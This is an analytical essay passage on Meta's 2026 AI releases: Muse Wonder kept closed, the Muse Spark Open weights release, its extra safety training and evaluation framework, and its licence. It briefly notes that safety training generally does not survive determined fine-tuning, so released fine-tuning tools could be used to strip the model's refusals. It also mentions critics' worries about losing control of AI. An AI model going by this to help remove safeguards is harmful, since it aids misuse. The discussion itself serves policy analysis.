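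The essay drew criticism from people who worry about losing control of AI. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has power, when the more basic problem is whether people can control the systems at all. Zuckerberg does accept that a self-improving AI could come to outweigh everyone else, and to prevent this he wants people to direct most of the world's AI towards their own goals. That plan depends on people being able to direct their AI reliably, which his critics doubt. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" and called for a pause in advanced AI development.

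### Muse Wonder and Wang's reason for keeping it closed

Muse Spark 1.3 came out three weeks after the essay. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wang called the model competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and better at coding than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta hadn't decided whether to publish the new model's weights.

On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it had developed under the code name Watermelon. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the model and a companion, Muse Wonder Full, as the company's most capable, built on larger base models than Muse Spark 1.3 was. Developers could use Muse Wonder through Meta's API and its coding tool, Muse Code, but Muse Wonder Full was available only to Muse Code subscribers. Meta planned to add Muse Wonder to its personal agent, starting with paying users.

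*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported Wang's claim that the new model matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. The article said the claim came without benchmarks, though Meta's launch post did compare the models with competitors. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, ranked the Wonder models on traditional benchmarks behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and level with the latest from OpenAI and Google (Lambert, 2026).

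Meta did not say at the launch whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights. Three days later, according to Constantin, Wang told Bloomberg that Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models" "because of both safety and capabilities". Meta had often said that it didn't publish everything, but it now had a general rule against publishing the kind of model it used to publish.

Wang's brief explanation listed capabilities separately from safety, so he more likely meant that Meta didn't want to give away its best technology than that very capable models are more dangerous. His two reasons would then match the safety and business exceptions Zuckerberg described to Patel in 2024. Muse Wonder fits the business exception because Meta sold access to it from the first day. Wang had cited biological risks to explain why Muse Spark was closed, but he didn't identify a particular danger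 in this remark.

Constantin thought the rule was close to the opposite of what Zuckerberg had said five weeks earlier on the Sources podcast, where he called it quite dangerous for companies to train more advanced models and then not release them. The two positions conflict less than Constantin suggested, because in his essay Zuckerberg worried about laboratories "keeping them for themselves", and Meta lets outsiders use Muse Wonder. But outsiders use it on Meta's terms, so the rule does little to address Zuckerberg's broader concern about a few companies controlling the most powerful AI.

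The same article points to European law as another possible influence. The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk. The exemption therefore favors publishing a weaker model and keeping the strongest closed.

For Muse Spark Open the reward may be small or nonexistent. With 42 billion active parameters, the rule of thumb puts the model at the Act's line of 10²⁵ FLOP after:

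10²⁵ / (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10¹³ tokens

That is 40 trillion tokens, about what Meta reported for Llama 4 Scout, so Muse Spark Open could be above or below that figure. Its licence is also probably too restrictive to count as free and open. Muse Glimmer is much more likely to qualify for the exemption, but an exemption for a 30-billion-parameter model can't explain much about how Meta treats its flagship.

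### Muse Spark Open: larger than the 405B, but not the flagship

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion total parameters for the model, 42 billion of them active. That is twice the total parameter count of Llama 3.1 405B and about a tenth of its active count. In July 2024, the largest model Meta published was also its best. Muse Spark Open is larger, but Meta released it three days after Muse Wonder and six weeks after Muse Spark 1.3, both of which were stronger.

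It is also easier to run than the 405B, given enough memory. Meta advertised it as running on two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, which fits. To produce a token, the computers must read the active parameters, about 42 gigabytes. Each machine reads 1.2 terabytes per second, so if they take turns, this takes about 35 milliseconds, which allows at most 28 tokens per second. With the dense 405B, the same machines would have to read 405 gigabytes per token and could produce only about three tokens per second.

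Behemoth, at nearly 2,000 gigabytes, would need at least four of these computers and would run at about four tokens per second. So by late 2026, someone could in principle have run a model of Behemoth's size on desktop hardware, though slowly.

Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open above the Chinese model GLM 5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind two other Chinese models, GLM 5.3 (released in August) and Kimi K3 (released in July). He considered it the strongest American open model by a considerable margin. By his count, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western one before that week. He estimated that Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

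National competition is therefore a plausible motive for the release. Wang said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American. Meta could pursue that aim without publishing Muse Wonder, because a model some way behind the frontier was enough to lead other American open models.

### The safety case for publishing it

The open model is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Meta gave it extra safety training before publishing it. According to the model card, which Lambert quotes, this training should make the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta still recommended that developers add their own guardrails.

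Some observers suspected that the extra safety training had damaged Muse Spark Open, because it was weaker than Muse Spark 1.3, which came out earlier. Lambert thought 1.2 was the right comparison, and Muse Spark Open scored only one point below that version on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. If he was right, the safety training weakened the model very little.

Meta wrote that it had evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the new name for the policy it had called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April. It reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and said the model met the thresholds for release. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report soon. The full report on the first Muse Spark had also come out later, 20 days after the model. Releasing the model before the full report matters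 more with open weights, because Meta cannot withdraw the model if outside experts find a serious flaw in the tests.

Extra safety training helps most against people who download the model and ask it for something dangerous. It protects much less against people who retrain the model, because safety training has generally not survived determined fine-tuning. Retraining a model this large takes a lot of hardware, but on release day PyTorch, a software framework that many developers use to train models, offered tools for fine-tuning it and for training it with reinforcement learning. Developers need these tools for legitimate work, but people could also use them to remove the model's refusals.

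Meta said in its April framework that it would test for this by retraining a model itself before publishing the weights. The results of such a test would be the most important evidence for Muse Spark Open, but the launch post doesn't mention one. It also leaves out the model's risk rating and the board's role.

It also doesn't explain what had changed since April, when Meta rated the first Muse Spark high risk without safeguards. Version 1.2 was later and presumably better, so its weights should have been at least as dangerous unless Meta had removed dangerous knowledge from the model or found safeguards that survive retraining. Either is possible, and Meta had six months to work on it. Meta may also have changed the thresholds when it renamed the framework.

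Meta had meanwhile widened access to the Muse Spark models in steps. The first version was available mainly in Meta's own products. By July, Meta was offering Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API, which let them connect it to tools and write their own instructions for it. At each step, Meta learned more about how people used the models, but it learned little about the main risk of publishing the weights, because API users cannot retrain them.

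The model's position relative to others had certainly changed. In April Muse Spark was Meta's best model. By mid-October Meta had better ones to sell, and anyone could download stronger Chinese models, so Meta had less to lose commercially by publishing version 1.2. Publishing it probably also added less danger than publishing Muse Spark would have in April. That is a real safety argument, but it is weaker than it looks, because Lambert's rankings measure general ability and not how much a model helps with weapons. In April Meta had kept Muse Spark closed even though an open model did about as well on its weapons tasks.

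The timing also suggests that safety results were not the only reason for the decision. On 10 August, Zuckerberg promised to release the weights, and Meta was still planning the release in early September. Meta may have finished the important tests before he made the promise. If not, it had publicly committed to a release that its own policy might have forbidden, though the nine-week wait would have left time for more tests and safety training.

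### The licence

Meta published Muse Spark Open under the Muse Model License, which it said had "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Lambert found that the license contained nearly every restriction he had criticised in other open models over the previous few years.

A product that uses the model must display "Built with Muse". Companies that deploy it and earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate agreement with Meta. Users must also accept a policy on permitted uses, so the model is not open source in the strict sense. Companies may use it internally for research and applications.

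The revenue limit, which a firm reaches at $240 million a year, will affect many more companies than the old Llama limit of 700 million monthly users, which applied only to a few technology giants. Lambert explained that other developers of open models use similar clauses to get a share of the money that hosting companies make from their models. Meta's limit partly solves the commercial problem with open weights. A large cloud company can no longer sell access to the model without paying towards its development, so Meta can hope to earn something directly from a model it publishes.

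The terms also cover the model's outputs and anything developers build from it. Lambert thought this left it legally unclear whether developers could safely use the model to generate training data. In 2024 Meta had changed the Llama licence so that developers could use the 405B to teach other models, and Zuckerberg had defended distillation as a general principle two months before Muse Spark Open came out. Muse Glimmer is less restricted, and NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists generating synthetic data among its uses, but developers would be distilling from a much smaller model.

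Lambert still expected Muse Spark Open to do well. He noted that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and quality, and that this one was good enough for many businesses. He predicted that many people would ignore the licence and that Meta would pursue only the worst violations. But he considered complicated terms an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win back developers, who could by then choose from several stronger Chinese models.
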